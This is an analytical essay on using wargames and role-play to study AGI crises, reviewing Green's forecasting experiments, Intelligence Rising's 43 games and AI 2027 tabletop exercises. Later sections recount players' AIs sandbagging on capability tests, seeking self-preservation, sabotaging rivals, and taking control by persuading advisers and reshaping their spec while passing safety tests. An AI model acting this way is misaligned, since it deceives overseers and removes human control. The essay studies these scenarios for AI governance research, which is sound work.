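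The lists are a bigger problem for applying the results to AGI. Each had three to six possible decisions, including the real one, so everybody, even the people working alone, saw the correct answer before choosing. Schelling's claim, however, was about possibilities that an analyst would never put on the list. Green's experiments show that role-players choose better among known options, but not whether they find options that solitary thinkers miss. If they do, the experiments may understate the value of role-play, since the solitary judges were given those options. But a group can also invent a move that no real government would consider, and nobody yet has the outcome of a real AGI crisis to check it against.

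Green's conflicts also differ in kind from a crisis over AGI, which could easily meet all three of the conditions for role-play that Avin and colleagues take from Parson: interacting decisions, poorly known options, and many complex organisations that may have to work together. Most of Green's conflicts met only the first, because their options fitted on a short list and they usually involved no more than two or three parties. So the experiments provide little direct evidence about the problems for which Parson thought role-play most suitable.

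Avin and colleagues, drawing on Armstrong's work on forecasting, add that role-play needs both conflict between the decision makers and the prospect of large changes. If only small changes are likely, a forecaster can extrapolate from past examples. This is a reason not to extrapolate for AGI, but it doesn't show that players can foresee the large changes any better.

Players also have to know something about the people they represent. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, advised that a role-play should match the real situation in key respects and that players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent. Green's results suggest that the match can be loose. In eight of the seventeen steel company groups, he gave the leading roles to "natural leaders" and people good with numbers, and those groups did about as well as the rest. But even a student who has never worked in a hospital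 knows roughly how a pay dispute goes. Fewer people know what the head of an AI company can do in a crisis, and nobody has seen a superintelligence decide whether to deceive its developers. The evidence may carry over to players who represent presidents and chief executives in an AGI exercise, since those leaders are people under familiar pressures, but there is no reason to think it carries over to the player who represents the AI.

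AGI exercises also string many decisions together, while Green asked for only one. Suppose the story depends on five decisions, and players have a 62% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. They would get all five right about 9% of the time (0.62 to the fifth power), compared with about 0.3% at the 31% accuracy of unaided judgement. Role-play would still be far better, but the whole story would nearly always be wrong. Learning from how players respond at one point, such as a rival's offer to pause, is more reasonable than treating the ending as a forecast. Even that response depends on the facilitator's account of what the technology can do, whereas people who knew the facts wrote the descriptions in Green's experiments.

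### Rules for using games as evidence

Political scientists who study nuclear crises also have little data, because such crises are rare. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, explain how researchers can design wargames or use the records of old ones. As Tecott (2022) notes in *Article Review 157*, they define a wargame by four features: human players, a scenario that immerses them, rules that limit them, and outcomes that follow from what they do. By this definition, an exercise is at best a partial wargame if the next piece of news arrives regardless of what the players choose.

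They argue for games on the grounds of "ecological validity", the extent to which people behave in a test as they would in the real world. They expect players to behave more realistically than survey participants because players are more immersed, interact with each other and face the consequences of their own decisions. They also think experienced officials resemble real decision makers more closely than the usual survey participants do. They present these claims as hypotheses for others to test. Green's experiments support the claim about interaction but provide little evidence on experienced players, because he used so few. Two of his groups in the nurses' dispute had experience as negotiators, managers or mediators. Neither reached agreement in the time available, though both picked the real outcome when he asked what would have happened next.

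Lin-Greenberg and colleagues divide the work into five steps, and an AGI exercise would have to make a choice at each:

1. Decide whether to observe what happens or run an experiment, and how many times to play.
2. Choose the players.
3. Set the rules, including the number of teams and moves and the way someone will decide results.
4. Write the scenario.
5. Collect and analyse the data.

Running a wargame as an experiment helps the organisers work out what caused a decision. Suppose they want to know whether evidence of misalignment makes a company delay a release. They could run the made-up Northgate exercise twenty times with different players, and in only ten of those games have the safety team discover that the model hides its mistakes. If eight of those ten groups delay the release, but only two of the other ten do, the evidence probably made the difference for players like these. If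 the organisers observe a single game and Northgate delays, they can't tell whether the evidence, the chief executive's personality or a threat from the White House caused the delay.

To isolate the effect of the warning in an experiment like this, the organisers would have to keep Calder and the White House much the same in every run, perhaps by scripting them. Players would then lose some of the free interaction that makes a game realistic. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues say the choice between control and realism should depend on the research question.

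They also advise designers to aim for realism rather than prediction, and to use games mainly to explain why something happened. Tecott, who taught at the US Naval War College, thought this understated what games can do. She argued that if researchers learn why players act in a certain way, they should be able to say something about what real leaders would probably do in similar conditions. She thought repeated, well-designed games should change researchers' estimates, though she didn't think one game could predict a crisis. Green's results favour her view, at least for disputes with known options.

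Tecott was more sceptical about whether people in a game behave as they would when millions of lives are at stake. She also doubted that findings from one scenario would hold in another, and agreed with Lin-Greenberg and colleagues that it is hard to represent how an adversary thinks. She advised researchers not to use games when they have real data on their question. This does not rule out games about AGI, because there is little real data on it, but that shortage also makes it harder to discover that a game was wrong.

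She was also worried about adjudication, because adjudicators often work quickly, don't explain their reasoning, and have goals of their own. They sometimes push a game where they want it to go. The designers' views can also shape a game before play begins. In the 1950s two divisions of RAND each created a political-military wargame, and according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), each game reflected its division's approach to politics, psychology and culture. In an AGI exercise, a facilitator who thinks alignment is hard can make the AI misaligned and then report that the players lost control of it. That result would be weak evidence about AI, though what the players did before losing control might still be evidence about how people behave.

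Using a game to teach creates a similar difficulty. Tecott noted that designers who want players to leave more worried about nuclear escalation may build a different game from researchers who want to measure its risk. Avin and colleagues designed their game, which became Intelligence Rising, both to train people and to explore possible futures. They made AI progress fast partly because leaders would need to be ready if it were fast, and partly to make the game more engaging and dramatic. They tell players this in every debrief, but a researcher who wants to know whether leaders would race under slower progress would still need to run a different game.

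## Facilitators' findings from 43 games of Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* combines three facilitators' recollections of 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. Some findings challenge assumptions in the written scenarios. Karnofsky's Magma, for example, holds its AI back until it is reliably aligned, but no team in these games delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. Other findings follow largely from the game's rules, and readers need some knowledge of how the game works to tell the two kinds of finding apart.

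### The rules

After two years of free-form games, Avin and colleagues wrote a more structured version with eight roles: the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and the Chinese company Tencent. In later games, a team of two or three people usually runs each organisation. By March 2025 the teams could include OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*.

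Each team has four resources: hard power (military strength), soft power (influence), cyber power (the ability to hack others and resist hacking) and a budget. Teams also have "talent", which represents researchers, data and computing power combined, and they assign it to AI projects. A four-level chart called a technology tree shows which discoveries make others possible.

In *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of briefing slides for players, teams earn rewards for discoveries. A general language model adds one unit of talent, a product built on it adds a point to the budget, and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power. Some applications also cause "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce. Unaddressed concerns lower a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10.

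Each turn represents two years and takes about half an hour to play. The teams negotiate, then each assigns its talent and chooses two actions, at least one of them public. Teams can choose any actions they think of, but the designers allowed only two so that teams would have to prioritize. The facilitator then resolves all the moves together by rolling six-sided dice, with a 5 or 6 counting as a success.

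The fourth level of the tree leads to "radically transformative AI", the designers' term for AI they expect to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be AGI, which in this game means a single system pursuing goals, or a broad collection of AI services. A team wins by developing either of these safely, or by getting one of its four resources three points above the next highest and keeping that lead for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or somebody develops transformative AI without enough safety work. A dice roll usually settles whether the AI was safe.

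### An invented turn

Suppose Alphabet begins the third turn with six units of talent. During the negotiations, its players assure both governments that safety comes first. Alphabet then secretly assigns four units to the next level of language research and the other two to a product that automates office work. It uses its public action to propose a joint safety laboratory with Tencent and its private action to strengthen its defences against hacking. The Chinese government publicly welcomes the laboratory and secretly tries to hack Alphabet.

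The facilitator rolls four dice for the secret research, one for each unit of talent. If a single 5 or 6 is enough, Alphabet has about an 80% chance of a breakthrough, and it gets one. The hackers get three dice, which would give them a 70% chance against an undefended target. They also succeed, so China learns of the breakthrough without Alphabet knowing.

The facilitator then announces the public news. The two companies are opening a laboratory, and Alphabet's new product has put many office workers out of a job. Neither government has used an action to help the workers, so global stability falls by a point. In the fourth turn, the Chinese players must decide how to respond to a company that talks about safety while secretly racing.

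### How the facilitators pooled their memories

Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher helped design the game and between them facilitated all 43 runs, some together. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any, led the effort to collect what they had learned. They agreed on three questions: what decision makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours recurred, and how running the game had changed their own views. Each facilitator listed answers alone, and then the three sorted them into named groups on virtual sticky notes in a session led by Saeri.

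This procedure is more careful than three people writing down their impressions, but it relies on the patterns they remember rather than on counts. After each game, the facilitators were meant to fill in a form describing what had happened and ranking eleven themes, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. Saeri gave each of them a summary of their own forms as a reminder, and the rest came from memory, sometimes years later. Dramatic events, such as a nuclear war in the last ten minutes, are probably easier to remember than a quiet treaty. When the facilitators say that something happened in "quite a few games", readers can't tell whether they mean 6 or 20.

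The three sets of memories are not independent, because the facilitators regularly exchanged lessons between games. The players were also a narrow group. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Most groups heard about the game by word of mouth, and five games took place at effective altruism conferences, a movement in which many people work on AI risk. Eight games were held entirely online, one was in Singapore, and the rest were in Europe or the United States. The players knew more about AI than most people, but many probably also shared the designers' expectations about how companies and governments behave.

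### The twelve patterns

The table sets each pattern beside a rule, or a habit of the facilitators, that affects it.

| Pattern | What the facilitators recall | What in the game affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage and cyberwarfare | Teams steal research and condemn others in public for doing the same | Teams can act in secret, and cyber power is a resource |
| Several winners | Rivals often reach transformative AI in the same final turn | Published breakthroughs help every team |
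| Races between companies | Companies preach safety and often neglect it | Advanced research leads to victory |
| Races cause instability | The runner-up sometimes attacks the leader | Only safe transformative AI or a large lead in a resource wins |
| National blocs | Companies side with their own governments, most closely in China | Each government has a company from its own country in the game |
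| Taiwan | Blockades and invasions matter but rarely decide the game | Chip supplies affect research |
| Cooperation is hard | It usually takes a government takeover or partnership | Facilitators make takeovers harder in the United States |
| Slow government policy | Governments react to the last problem, and stability falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn | Each government has two actions per turn |
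| US elections | A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupts agreements | Dice decide an election every two turns |
| Autonomous weapons | The US government presses companies to build them, sometimes in exchange for resources | The weapons are in the technology tree |
| Accumulating resources | Teams compete for researchers, data and computing power | More talent means more research |
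| Supply disruptions | Losing chips slows AI without stopping it, and increases mistrust | The facilitator decides how much research a team loses |

The facilitators say that experts in international relations would expect many of these patterns, though not all of them.

### Companies that promise safety

Company teams spend a good deal of time persuading both governments, including the rival one, that AI safety matters. But as they approach transformative AI, they put most of their talent into building it, and either leave safety research until the very end or try to get governments to pay for it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports that in almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy such an AI the option of delaying. No team chose to delay over imminent safety concerns.

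This pattern is stronger evidence than most others, because "no team" is close to a count and a facilitator would probably remember an exception. Many players also had backgrounds that made them aware of AI safety. If even they would not wait when playing a company, a scenario writer needs a good reason to have a company wait.

The games may overstate how reckless real companies would be, though. Players who worry about AI may portray companies as reckless because they already believe that real ones are. The choice also often came in the final turn, so players who delayed had no later turn in which to deploy a safer system and win, whereas a real company would still be operating after a delay.

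The facilitators recall games in which players paused before anyone reached transformative AI, though players who were one move from winning did not stop. They say these pauses often prevented a catastrophe, but they consider that much caution perhaps less realistic.

### Theft, ties and force

Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. Early on, teams hack their rivals to spy on or sabotage their work, and governments also use older methods, such as bribing a company's employees. Later, one bloc often has the best AI, and the other uses its greater cyber power to steal it. Companies and governments sometimes pool their cyber power for defence, but attackers can still get through with a lucky roll. Some teams learned only at the end that a rival had stolen years of their work.

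*AI 2027* also has China steal the leading American model, so an author can think of theft without a game. The games add some detail about how players respond to the threat. The facilitators found that military build-ups were less destabilising than cyber build-ups, perhaps because military build-ups are visible and teams can often build up cyber power in secret. Players also seemed to feel that hacking broke fewer norms than using force.

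Rivals often reach transformative AI in the same turn. Each then rolls separately for safety, and the story ends badly if any of their systems is unsafe. If each system independently has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is 64% with two teams and about 51% with three. This is a problem for any plan that relies on a careful company building it first, since a careless one may do so soon afterwards. However, facilitators sometimes cause these ties by announcing a breakthrough as an independent discovery that every team can use, so the number of ties depends partly on how quickly the facilitators think ideas spread.

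When one bloc was about to win, the runner-up sometimes attacked with hackers, troops or autonomous weapons, and in a few games a team used nuclear weapons. The facilitators think the trailing side felt justified because it expected to live permanently under its rival's values. China sometimes also attacked when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. Fighting never improved the outcome of a game. It destroyed data centres and safety research and gave everyone a reason to deploy in a hurry.

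Giving the losing side its own player makes these attacks harder to overlook. But they tend to come just before the game ends, so the players who launch them don't have to live through the war and may be readier to start one than a real government would be.

### Blocs, takeovers and agreements

Players for the Chinese government and the Chinese company often spend most of their turns planning together at the same table, though the facilitator introduces them as separate teams and nobody tells them to cooperate. American companies usually side with their government too, but they want something in return, such as lighter regulation, and they act without its knowledge much more often. By the middle of the game, companies and governments are setting up joint organisations. Near the end, governments often try to nationalise companies or form partnerships with them. One reader found this move missing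 from *AI 2040*, though the players seem to make it to win or control the race, not to please voters.

The facilitators also report that complete nationalisation is easier in China. This partly reflects their own view of American politics rather than something the players discovered. When the US team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitators may require an extra dice roll for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company, which may be sensible.

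Agreements to slow AI down or develop it jointly are rare, and usually at least one team with a lot of AI research cheats on them. In games with such a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder the more effort the parties have put into verification. The question may itself encourage cheating, since it reminds every player that cheating is possible. Still, players don't always take an option they are offered, as the refusals to delay deployment show.

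Negotiations in the last turn usually fail. The facilitators saw better results when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on rigorous verification. Avin and colleagues had noticed in earlier games that players reached agreements more easily when cooperation started early or an accident gave everyone a common threat. The AI Futures Project came to a similar view of verification by writing *AI 2040*, so a careful author can reach this conclusion without a game.

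### Players in unfamiliar roles

An election can replace a Democratic president with a Republican one halfway through a game, but the same people go on playing the US government. The facilitators found that even American players were not good at switching quickly between playing presidents of different parties. This weakens their claim that a change from a Democrat to a Republican usually disrupts agreements and tends to end badly for the world.

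Players portrayed new Republican presidents in very different ways. The facilitators take this as a sign of how uncertain a real president's behaviour would be, but the players' difficulty with the role could also explain it. Gruetzemacher nevertheless told Axios that races in the game are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. Having a different player take the role of the new president would help show how much of the effect on races comes from the change of power.

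The games are also weak evidence about how the Chinese government would behave. The facilitators report that players made China at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and more predictable. But most players came from Europe or the United States, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. The facilitators add that players who were confident in a role did not necessarily portray it accurately.

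Government players also struggled to think of inventive policies. The facilitators conclude that governments need outside experts early. That may be true, but the games are weak evidence for it, because two or three people play a government with half an hour and two actions, while a real government has thousands of officials who can work on many problems at once.

Playing in a group did not always widen players' imagination. Players often objected to a future in which one company became rich enough to control everything. The facilitators thought this objection might be realistic, but it might also show that players couldn't imagine something so unfamiliar, even though the East India Company offers a partial precedent. A game is no better than a single author at exploring an idea that everyone at the table rejects.

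### What changed the facilitators' minds

Running the games made all three facilitators much more worried about a race, and especially a war between states over AI. They came to think that countries with opposing values need to agree, before anyone has transformative AI, that each will keep its autonomy afterwards. Without such an agreement, the side that is behind has a reason to attack.

They also became more accepting of a possible Chinese victory. All three live in Britain or the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, but they would prefer a Chinese victory that left Western states their autonomy to a global catastrophe. That preference doesn't depend on the games, but their greater comfort with a Chinese victory may, since they often saw mostly Western players produce games in which China won with safer AI. They recognise that nobody knows how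 to stop a winner from breaking a promise to respect the other side's autonomy. Both sides would have to build safeguards into their AI and let somebody check them, which would require unprecedented cooperation on their most sensitive technology.

The facilitators now doubt that information and lobbying are enough to change how companies and governments develop AI, and think somebody has to change the incentives these organizations face. To their chagrin, AI progress has been closer to the deliberately fast pace they set in the game than to their own estimates. That pace is the closest the study comes to a successful forecast, though the facilitators chose it for teaching and it did not result from anything the players did.

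The facilitators believe that players changed their minds too. Players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first turns, especially in games held before ChatGPT came out, and about catastrophic risks later in the game. Many left with more humility about planning after other teams wrecked their strategies. These are impressions from conversations during and just after play.

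Better evidence should exist, because CSER says that players fill in surveys before and after the game and that publications will follow. The 2024 version of *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* names one of these publications, a paper by Lara Mani and the three facilitators on how well the game works. That paper's results do not appear to be public yet.

### Whether the rules produced the races

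A game about an AI race may produce races because its rules reward racing. The facilitators don't list this among the study's limitations, but they acknowledge most of the facts behind it. They designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act first, and they call it "implicitly zero sum". They also say that, as designers and facilitators, they push the story in particular directions. Avin and colleagues had earlier made talent scarce partly to create tension between the teams.

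This pressure can be strong. Under the rules in the briefing slides, a team that gives up on transformative AI can win only by getting far ahead in military power, cyber power, influence or money. No team wins just because the game ends with the world stable and no transformative AI built. Each team must also assign all its talent every turn, so it can move researchers to safety work but can't leave them idle.

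Avin and colleagues reported that in almost all of the early games, players kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they had, even when the benefits were unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous. The designers had not yet written formal victory conditions, so those can't have caused the behaviour. But the structured games already had a technology tree, which encourages players to advance along it. The free-form games, which had no tree, also led to secret research, espionage and the poaching of researchers. They led to international agreements on AI as well, and their outcomes varied too much for Avin and colleagues to say which was typical.

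The objection applies to some patterns more than others. Stability falls largely because the rules attach harmful side effects to new products and give governments few actions to deal with them. The facilitators are alarmed that humanity's survival so often depended on a dice roll, but they chose to settle it that way. No rule required the Chinese teams to sit together or company players to lobby a rival government about safety, so those choices are better evidence of how people like these players behave in these roles.

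The choice of teams also matters. The facilitators defend having so few by citing early games in which actors that neither built nor governed advanced AI had few options and rarely changed the outcome. But the facilitators also decided what those actors could achieve. They concede that the game gave start-ups only a minor role, although start-ups later led much of the field.

Intelligence Rising can provide evidence about what people do once they are in a race, but not about how likely the race is. Axios therefore went too far in reporting that the project validates fears that runaway competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe AI.

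The facilitators would like other groups to build their own games and compare results. *AGI development role-playing game*, an existing adaptation by a player, adds a team of AI alignment researchers and makes declaring a winner optional. The charity that now runs Intelligence Rising also has Science 2030, a simulation about AI in scientific research. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* describes it as a way to explore the next five years.

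A more direct test would be to change only the victory conditions of Intelligence Rising. For example, every team could win if global stability was still above 5 at the end and nobody had deployed an unsafe AI. If company teams then began to accept the facilitator's offer of a delay, their refusals in the 43 games would probably reflect the old rules more than how companies behave.

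## Players' reports from the AI Futures Project exercise

According to the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance's *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the AI Futures Project's exercise asks players to do what their actor realistically would, given what that actor knows and wants. Unlike Intelligence Rising, it doesn't reward teams for winning a race, yet most games still end with somebody building superintelligence. The pressure to build it must therefore come from the starting position, the set schedule for AI progress, or players' beliefs about their actors.

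Most of the public evidence about this exercise is a short summary by the organisers and accounts that individual players chose to write. These give a fair idea of what happened in a few games, but they are poor evidence of what usually happens.

### How a session runs

The AI Futures Project says the exercise takes about four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. The usual roles are the US government, the leading American AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. The company's leadership and its safety team can have separate players. In the game that Adler joined, the President sat beside a chief of staff, and one man played the entire AI safety community. A facilitator plays the rest of the world. The Montréal group calls this person "Reality" and has them rule on contested actions and roll dice when the outcome is uncertain.

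Play starts in April 2027 of the scenario *AI 2027*, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the weights and can run its own copy. The organisers chose this moment because they think governments are unlikely to intervene much before somebody automates research engineering, and because they doubt any AI company will soon be secure enough to keep China out. They expect major governments to consider extreme moves after April 2027, so the players take over at about the point where the choices of a few leaders begin to matter most.

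The exercise starts from a slightly different position than *AI 2027*. In the scenario, China steals a model called Agent-2 in February, a month before OpenBrain has its superhuman coder, Agent-3, and China is still working with Agent-2 in August. If the organisers' description of the exercise is exact, China begins the game with the superhuman coder, so the race is tighter than in the scenario. The exercise also assumes the theft, whereas in Intelligence Rising it was up to the players.

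Each round lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months. Unless the players slow it down, AI improves on the schedule of *AI 2027*. In that story, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 4 times faster in March 2027, 10 times faster in June and 50 times faster in September, and superintelligence arrives in December. Players have three to nine rounds before then.

Nine months is very little time for diplomacy, and the schedule is uncertain. The scenario's writers think it plausible that AI could make this progress up to five times more slowly or more quickly, so the nine months could be as long as nearly four years or as short as less than two months. A treaty that players can't arrange in a handful of rounds might be possible in four years.

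A dice roll determines the AI's goals, which may be aligned, misaligned or a mixture of the two, and the other players may not know the result. The organisers set the odds for the roll, so the share of games that end with the AI in control is not an estimate of the real risk.

Local groups have changed the format. The Montréal version starts in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. The plan for a Munich session had ten-minute turns, each representing one month, and roles including Sam Altman, Xi Jinping and *The New York Times*. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, one person who had played the project's own game recalled that it lasted more than six hours and thought they had learned about as much from an hour and a half of The Endgame. So two people who have "played the AI 2027 game" may have played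 under quite different conditions.

### What the games contributed to AI 2027

The project's two counts of the exercises behind *AI 2027*, about 25 and "more than a dozen", are compatible. The count of about 25 fits better with the statement that hundreds of different people took part, because 25 sessions of 8 to 14 people have 200 to 350 places for players.

It is much harder to tell what these sessions changed in the text. The AI Futures Project lists wargames among its sources, along with trend extrapolation, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasts. Readers can't easily trace an event in the story to something a player did.

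The games probably mattered most for the second half of the forecast. The writers say they relied heavily on extending trends in computing power and test results to forecast events through the end of 2026. From 2027, the forecast has AI speeding up AI research, which makes those trends a worse guide. The exercise starts in April 2027, so it covers the months for which the writers had the least other evidence.

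The organisers report that the games varied widely. In some, governments were inattentive and let the leading company take power. In others, China invaded Taiwan or the fighting grew into a third world war. The AI followed human intentions in some games but not in others. The organisers say only cyberattacks happened every time, which is less striking given that the game opens just after China has stolen an American company's most valuable secret. *AI 2027* describes only two of these paths.

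In the AI 2027 scenario, the companies behind the leader mostly act together, but in the wargames they were separate. In the discussion of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a critique of the scenario, someone who appears to be one of the scenario's writers said of these companies that "in our wargames we don't lump them all together". Over the previous six months, the same person had come to think that the race was closer than the scenario suggests, but didn't say whether the games were the reason. Separate companies give the leader more to worry about, since one rival may agree to slow down while another uses the opportunity to catch up. Players could explore that more easily than readers of the scenario.

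### A person playing a superintelligence

Adler described the game in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, under the subtitle "My afternoon as a rogue artificial intelligence". He played a self-preserving AI that gained abilities each round, including the ability to train even more powerful AI. In the title, he says the experience changed how he thinks about AI risk.

A change of mind like this is evidence that the exercise affects people. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a dice roll determined the AI's motive and Adler chose its plans. He had also already been thinking about that motive. Less than two weeks before publishing his account, he published an article on whether ChatGPT would risk a user's life to avoid being shut down, subtitled "It's dangerous if AI has a survival instinct".

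Adler pointed out the main difficulty with the role, which was that he was not actually a superintelligence and his plans were probably all worse than a real one's would be. In September 2027 of the scenario, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at about 50 times human speed. In one month, they would do as much thinking as one person would in 1.25 million years, while the player gets half an hour.

Because the AI in the game is supposed to become cleverer than the person playing it, its victories should count for more than its defeats. If a human player finds a way for the AI to take control, a more capable AI could presumably find it too, provided the facilitator was right that the plan would work. But if the humans defeat the AI, they may only have defeated its player. The exception is when people stop AI development early, because the AI then never becomes much cleverer than its player.

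The facilitator can make up for a weak plan by deciding that it succeeds. For example, the player might say that the AI persuades a general to disobey orders, without knowing what it would say, and the facilitator might allow this because the AI is supposed to be highly persuasive. The result then depends on how persuasive the facilitator believes such an AI would be. The person who compared the project's wargame with The Endgame found this frustrating in both. They wanted to trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies, but felt that the game master only had time for quick, improvised rulings.

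Another commenter on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* suggested letting an online audience play the AI together, so that the AI could think of more and do more than the human teams. A crowd would at least come closer to the amount of work many copies of a model could do. But it might be worse at keeping a secret or sticking to one plan, and it might still miss whatever people in general miss.

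Despite these problems, the people playing AIs have done things that a scenario writer might not have considered. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned Agent-4 likes pushing AI research forward. But in one exercise, all the AIs were misaligned and refused to start a runaway cycle of self-improvement, because they had the same alignment problem as their developers and didn't think they could control the superintelligences that would result.

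In another game, the American AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know it. Whenever Western officials tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming. They were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. Its player explained afterwards that the AI had wanted a smooth transition to a world with AGI. In a third game, the Trump administration and its allies took over the AI company, and the AI stopped improving its own capabilities until people it trusted were in power, though it was still willing to sabotage China's work in the meantime.

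These moves came from people who had to decide what an AI with particular goals would do next, which is the kind of contribution Schelling expected from games. How likely a real AI would be to make them is a separate question. Some people discussing the refusal to self-improve objected that an AI would face the same pressure as a human company, because another company's AI might go ahead if it held back. They also said it would have reason to believe that its alignment methods were good enough. Others replied that humans race partly because they are unsure how real the danger is, and that a more intelligent AI would be less uncertain.

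Both arguments are plausible, and a game can't show which is right, because a human player has to guess how well a superhuman AI would judge the danger. The refusal is still a possibility worth considering, and an author who assumes that every misaligned AI would want a more powerful successor needs to explain why.

### Two games with one cautious government

One participant has described online two versions of the exercise, which differed in which government took the danger seriously. In the first, which was similar to *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the participant expects a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

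In the second version, "Optimal China", China's government was the worried and competent one. It considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The players for the American companies, Europe and the safety community acted as they expected their real counterparts to act, and this time the AIs won easily.

Success in negotiations depends heavily on what each side gets if the talks fail. In the Plan A game, the United States could walk away and probably win the race, at some risk of losing control to AI. China could expect to lose the race, so it was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it some share of the future. It made a counterproposal, but even economic partners like Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

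In Optimal China, the United States could still walk away and probably win, and it no longer minded the risk. Even if China put all its resources into catching up on computing power and did better than the Americans on safety, it would have nothing the Americans wanted.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose that control of the future is worth 100 points, and that if the countries race and no AI takes over, the United States wins nine times out of ten. American leaders who see a 50% risk of an AI takeover value the race at 45 points, half of 90. On the same assumptions, China's chance of winning is worth 5 points. A safe pause preserves all 100 points, 50 more than the race is worth to the two countries combined, so both gain from any split that gives the United States more than 45 and China more than 5.

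If American leaders ignore the risk of a takeover, they value the race at 90 points and will turn down any split that gives them less. China still sees the risk and expects only 5 points from racing. So both would in principle gain from a split of 92 points to 8. But that split looks a lot like the American dominance that China had ruled out, and it would give the United States only 2 points more than it expects from racing.

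On this reading, China failed for two reasons. First, its position was weak, in large part because it had much less computing power. *AI 2027* puts American companies' share of the world's AI computing power in August 2027 at about 70% and China's at about 10%. Second, the goal that the variant gave China ruled out the one concession that might have interested an American government unworried by AI. A Chinese government that feared extinction much more than American dominance would have had slightly more to offer.

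A weakness of *AI 2040* is that it assumes a determined American government that wants a deal. This assumption would matter less if a cautious China could bring about the pause instead. The Optimal China game suggests that China can't, at least when the game starts about nine months before superintelligence. *AI 2027* makes a similar prediction. In its scenario for August 2027, China fears losing the race and has an interest in an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere.

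The agreement between the game and the text only mildly supports either, because the same organisation devised both, and the Montréal group, for one, recommends *AI 2027* to its players as background reading. The two games also differed in more than which government was worried. The dice could have given the AI different goals, and a change of players could have mattered as much as a change of policy. With one game of each version, nobody can separate these effects. The bargaining argument is more convincing than the results because it does not depend on the games.

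In the Optimal China game, non-nuclear missile strikes also destroyed data centres and with them much of the world's stock of AI chips. This had the less obvious effect of making Taiwan even more important, because it makes most new chips. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power and Taiwan adds 3 a month. If strikes destroy 70 units, a month of Taiwan's production rises from 3% of the total to 10% of the remaining stock. The participant noted that the same thing could happen peacefully, for instance if somebody invented a much more efficient type of AI that needed a new kind of chip. The existing stock would then matter much less, and whoever made the new chips would become more important.

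### Advisers, tests and instructions

The AIs in Optimal China gained control largely by persuasion. The participant argued that once AI passes a certain level, everyone of strategic importance needs AI advisers because their opponents have them. The AIs could then use any conflict between people to advance their own aims. They gained control when they were very good at persuasion but not yet superhuman, so the result depends less than most on a person's ability to imagine a superintelligence. It still depends on whether real people would trust their advisers as readily as the players did, and the participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive.

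Persuasion can also defeat a safeguard that otherwise works. AI companies write a specification, or "spec", that sets out how a model should behave. A misaligned AI may follow its spec and be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction from people. But if the same AI advises the people who write the spec, it can gradually persuade them to change it until the spec reflects the AI's values, without breaking any rules. The participant concluded that developers should perhaps lean towards more corrigibility, and take special care that AIs do not gain undue influence over their users.

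The companies' safety tests didn't catch the problem because they mainly checked for outrageous behaviour. The AI in this game sought power but respected some ethical limits, so it would have avoided such behaviour anyway. As far as the participant knew, there were no good tests for power-seeking and persuasion, because it is difficult to build a realistic situation where they can be observed. Such a test would have to give an AI the chance to influence somebody important over several months, and the tester would have to be able to tell influence from good advice.

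This result depends partly on what the facilitator allowed the tests to detect. But it draws attention to a kind of AI that would never kill anyone and still wants to end up in charge. Such an AI is easy to overlook when people sort AIs into safe and treacherous, and it could pass a test designed to detect willingness to kill.

The players used OpenAI's real spec as a guide to how the AIs would behave. To the extent that an AI wanted to follow the spec, it put principles such as human rights first and obeying its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) second. So during a power struggle inside an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the system prompt. The person playing the AIs also had AIs with different system prompts come into conflict.

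A reader of this account thought the game should have gone further, because they expected an AI's goals to come mostly from its instructions rather than its training. The world would then contain thousands or millions of AIs with the same abilities but different aims. One of the organisers replied that the game did have many such groups, but they were very unequal. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres, which worked together under almost the same instructions, made up 20% of all AIs at first and a little over half at one point. The five largest groups controlled roughly 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people.

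The organiser's simplification seems reasonable as long as a few companies own most of the chips, but it would be less so after a pause. The public had access to the most advanced AIs during part of the game, and the organiser thought these AIs could have changed the outcome if the leading companies had paused.

### Whether players find the best moves

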